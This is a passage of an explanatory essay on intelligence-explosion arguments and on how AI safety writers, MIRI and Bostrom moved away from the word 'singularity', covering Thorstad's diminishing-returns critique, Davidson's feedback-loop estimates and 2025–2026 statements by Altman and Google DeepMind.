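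| Type of explosion | What AI automates | Slowest delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI algorithms, data and other software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip research | Many months to put new chip technology into production | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip research and chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% |

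The explosion they think is most likely to accelerate therefore also has the longest delays. A slow loop with strong returns could have k well above 1 and still leave people years to react, while a software loop could move much faster but is more likely to slow down.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad doubts that the returns would stay high enough. He is willing to assume that AI may approach human intelligence, but questions whether it would then improve itself rapidly through many orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

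Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in semiconductors also fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained Moore's Law only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

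Davidson and colleagues, who were not replying to Thorstad, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of chips. They estimate that each doubling of research inputs produced five doublings of computing power per dollar. The two sets of figures agree closely. If chips kept improving at the same pace while research productivity fell eighteen-fold, research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Transistors per chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of output, even though every step was harder than the last.

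Thorstad is right that returns diminished, but automated progress could still accelerate. In an automated loop, better computers mean more AI researchers, so the output of one round adds to the effort available for the next. Progress accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the output. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both acceleration and a slowdown.

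Thorstad has a good answer to optimistic readings of these numbers. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he supported this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objected that one favourable comparison from the early days of computing does not show that returns stay high later. Estimates from past chip and software research have a similar weakness, because nobody has observed returns far above the human level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out growth to infinity without strong assumptions about what happens outside that range.

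Thorstad's evidence from performance tests is less convincing. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in areas such as chess, where researchers measure playing strength by Elo rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in Elo means that a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the choice of scale.

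He also argues that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes almost instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to endless acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

### AI research in 2026

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the lab's AI progress. In November its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

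The two statements are compatible. If each advance takes more work than the last and AI supplies the extra work, AI can be a major factor in progress while the rate of progress stays the same. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that assists human scientists, and its effects show little about what would happen after full automation.

Yudkowsky seems to rely less on self-improvement than he did in 2007. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, reports that he now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce large leaps in capability before recursive self-improvement begins. If he is right, human researchers could build a superintelligence before the loop he described in 2007 begins.

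## How AI safety writers moved away from the word "singularity"

In 2007 Yudkowsky wanted people to stop mixing up the meanings of "Singularity", but he later told them to "forget the word". He explained on the page of his website that introduces his writings on the subject that the term had a much narrower meaning when the institute began and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's Law.

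He replaced it with two claims. The first was that technology would soon, on a historical scale, break the upper limit on intelligence that has held since *Homo sapiens* appeared. The second was Good's intelligence explosion. The first claim belongs to the event horizon school, so he left out only accelerating change. He still listed the 2007 essay first in his recommended reading.

It is unclear whether Yudkowsky turned against the word before or after the institute renamed itself MIRI in January 2013. The page that gives this advice uses the new name but also describes a book as due in late 2006. He evidently updated the page piecemeal, and may only have put the new name into an older sentence.

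### Writers who used the three schools

The institute hired Michael Anissimov as its media director in early 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That year Kurzweil and others launched Singularity University to teach leaders about fast-advancing technologies. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reported that this irritated Anissimov, who pointed out that three competing schools used the word "singularity". He said he was closer to the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools than to Kurzweil's. It did not matter to him whether technology was speeding up, slowing down or standing still, because superintelligence "would have a huge impact" regardless.

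Anissimov was making practical use of the essay's main point. If the schools are distinct, refuting Kurzweil's curves does not refute the case for worrying about superintelligence. Futurismic also suggested another possible motive, describing several thinkers as suddenly distancing themselves from Kurzweil's showmanship to make their own ideas more respectable.

Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, relied on the essay more directly. His *FAI FAQ draft* cited Sandberg for the many meanings of "technological singularity" and Yudkowsky's essay for the three it explained. He reversed Yudkowsky's order, putting the intelligence explosion first, and left out the division into core and strong claims and the conflicts between the strong ones. One reader replied that many versions of the Singularity were hybrids, and gave Kurzweil as an example.

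The wiki of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, simplified the essay similarly. Its entry on the Singularity lists the three schools and names the intelligence explosion as the site's main interest. It mentions a "strong version" of only that school and doesn't mention any contradictions between the schools. The three labels thus spread more widely than the reasoning behind them. The entry also credits Vinge with the argument that Yudkowsky illustrated with Deep Blue, which is doubtful because the argument doesn't appear in Vinge's 1993 paper.

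Muehlhauser was more careful in a chapter he wrote with Anna Salamon for an academic book. A draft he posted under his username, lukeprog's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011), separated the same three meanings and announced that the chapter would discuss only the intelligence explosion. The two authors then listed what they would not assume:

- that Moore's Law would continue;
- that the path of hardware would determine progress in software;
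- that technological trends would be exponential and not logistic, meaning that they would not level off;
- that progress would speed up and not slow down.

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued instead that an intelligence explosion was a "convergent" outcome, one that many different paths could lead to, as with the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets. Their argument did not depend on accelerating change, so it separated the two ideas more than Yudkowsky's essay, which had said that the schools' core claims support each other.

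The draft cited Sandberg for the variety of meanings and did not cite the 2007 essay. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had commented on the text, called the essay the "obvious ref" but thought an academic source would be better. Muehlhauser's FAQ shows he knew the essay, so the draft probably omitted it because of academic custom. A count of scholarly citations would understate how much people used the essay.

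The authors had not yet stopped using the word either. They still wrote about objections to "the singularity", and a reader urged them to write "a singularity caused by an intelligence explosion" in one passage. The finished chapter appeared in the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*.

### The sale of the Summit and the new name

In June 2012 a member of the Singularity Institute asked LessWrong readers to suggest a new name for it. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012) begins with a story about a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary of its ideas to an AI researcher. The researcher saw the word "Singularity", apparently read no further, and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves. The summary had not mentioned accelerating change, and the institute's researchers tended to be agnostic about Moore's Law.

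The post blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book, after which most people took "the singularity" to mean accelerating change. A friend of the post's author in Britain never used the word when discussing AI risk, because people there thought that idea of the singularity was "a bit mental". The suggested replacement names included the Center for AI Safety and the I. J. Good Institute.

Two of the replies suggest why explaining the difference had not been enough. One reader knew of a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another warned that people who already associated the word with Kurzweil could see any talk of different singularities as "internal doctrinal squabbling". If that reaction was common, distinguishing the meanings, as Yudkowsky had done, could work only for people already willing to listen.

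There were also reasons to keep the name. One reader noted that it attracted clever people who were interested in accelerating change and might then learn about AI risk. Another pointed out that the Summit was hard to separate from the rest of the organisation because it brought in much of the institute's revenue. According to the post, the institute would "almost certainly" keep its name for another year.

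On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under another name. Muehlhauser explained in the announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000 and that a new name would prevent confusion between the two organisations. Singularity University planned to expand the Summit to cover energy, biotechnology, medicine and other subjects.

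The Singularity Institute also wanted to change its focus. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that it had spent twelve years mainly on building a movement and would now put much more of its money into research. Most of the proceeds from the sale would go into a fund for a team working on "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI that is safe and beneficial to humans.

MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January and repeated that it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also advised a general name because an organisation's work can change. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) introduced a website that emphasised its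 technical research.

Supporters confirmed the confusion in a LessWrong discussion, *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*. One commenter said it came up in almost every conversation with people who did not know both organisations well, including nearly every journalist. Another said that people in the pub who had heard the word "singularity" replied "ah, Kurzweil!"

The institute could drop the word "singularity" without changing its purpose, because its formal aim had always been about AI, even though the word had been important to its publicity. Timelines reproduces the missions the institute gave in its American tax filings, beginning with "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" for 2000 to 2006. None of the missions up to 2013 contains the word.

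### Yudkowsky and Bostrom after the renaming

Two days after announcing its new name, MIRI published Muehlhauser's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. Later in 2013, Yudkowsky warned in his paper on the growth of machine intelligence that an intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup", which he said people now often called a "Singularity". In his 2007 essay, he had used that word for all three theses. In the paper, he left it to the accelerating change school and kept Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion", for his own subject. He reused the essay's multiplication factor, k, but did not cite the essay.

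Outside MIRI, the fullest explanation came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership. Bostrom avoided the word because writers had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and because it had gathered an "unholy (yet almost millenarian)" air of technological utopianism. Most of these meanings and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more precise terms. He was interested in the idea of an intelligence explosion, especially the prospect of machine superintelligence.

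Bostrom also discussed accelerating change. He reported Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom acknowledged that such growth is hard to imagine without minds much faster and more efficient than human ones, so anyone who believes in the pattern has some reason to expect such minds. But he placed little weight on the pattern and wrote that there were stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously. He too treated accelerating change and the intelligence explosion as separate theses, and based his case only on the second.

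### How much the essay contributed

People at the institute appear to have thought in the essay's categories. Anissimov and Muehlhauser both used its three schools, and the 2012 request for new names contrasted "accelerating change" with "intelligence explosion" as if LessWrong readers would know the difference. The distinction also gave them a reason to feel that the public had misunderstood their organisation. Without it, a critique of Kurzweil's curves might have looked like a fair criticism of the institute.

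The evidence that the essay caused the change of vocabulary is much weaker. The announcements of the sale and the new name do not mention it. Yudkowsky had also proposed distinguishing between the schools, rather than dropping the word. By dropping it, the institute in effect conceded that his solution had failed with the general public. The institute also did not need the essay to find a replacement, because "intelligence explosion" had been in print since 1965.

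There is clearer evidence for other causes. Kurzweil's fame explains why outsiders misunderstood the name, and the 2012 post gives it as the main problem. The wish for respectability appears in Futurismic's report, in the stories about dismissive academics and in MIRI's market research. The sale of the brand explains the timing, since the institute had until then expected to keep its name for at least another year. These causes are hard to separate, because Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University and the association with him helped damage the word's reputation.

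Bostrom's decision to drop the word is poor evidence for the essay's influence, because he could have reached both of his reasons without reading it. In the 1998 debate, he had distinguished three meanings himself, and More had made the religious comparison. Without the essay, the institute would probably still have sold the Summit and changed its name, though its staff might have found it harder to explain why they were not followers of Kurzweil.

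### Where the word survived

Philosophers, unlike the institute, kept using the word. Chalmers called his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, and Thorstad called his 2024 reply to this line of argument *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Both used the word for something close to Good's idea. Chalmers argued in three steps that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than humans, and that this will lead to AI far more intelligent still. According to LessWrong, he supported the first step by pointing out that evolution had already produced human intelligence and that computers might emulate a brain. The second and third steps depend on finding a method of building AI that people or machines can keep extending. None of the steps requires a smooth curve of technological progress, so Chalmers was using the word in the institute's sense.

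The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Intelligence explosion* uses Good's phrase as its title and adds that people sometimes call the event a "technological singularity, or singularity for short". This helps readers who search for the older word, but it leaves out the other two schools' meanings. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) went further and treated "superintelligence", "singularity", "strong AI" and artificial general intelligence as names for the same thing. The article was about Bostrom's book, which had dropped "singularity" to avoid this sort of confusion.

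In 2025 two heads of AI companies revived the black hole image. Elon Musk wrote on X that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity". He gave no argument, so his remark could refer to any of the three theses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected AI systems that could work out novel insights in 2026 and robots that could do tasks in the real world in 2027, and he described progress as "one smooth curve". Dated forecasts and smooth curves belong to the strong form of accelerating change. Altman also called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is a cautious form of the intelligence explosion. Although he used the term "event horizon", he supported that school least, because its strong claim rules out forecasts beyond the horizon.

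Researchers who study the feedback loop now mostly use "intelligence explosion" or "recursive self-improvement" instead of "singularity". Forethought used "intelligence explosion" in the titles of its 2025 and 2026 papers, and Kavukcuoglu spoke of "recursive self-improvement" at Google DeepMind. Recursive self-improvement is a process, so a laboratory can report it without predicting that it will end in superintelligence. But the term's meaning is widening too, since Altman and Kavukcuoglu both applied it to AI that assists human researchers.
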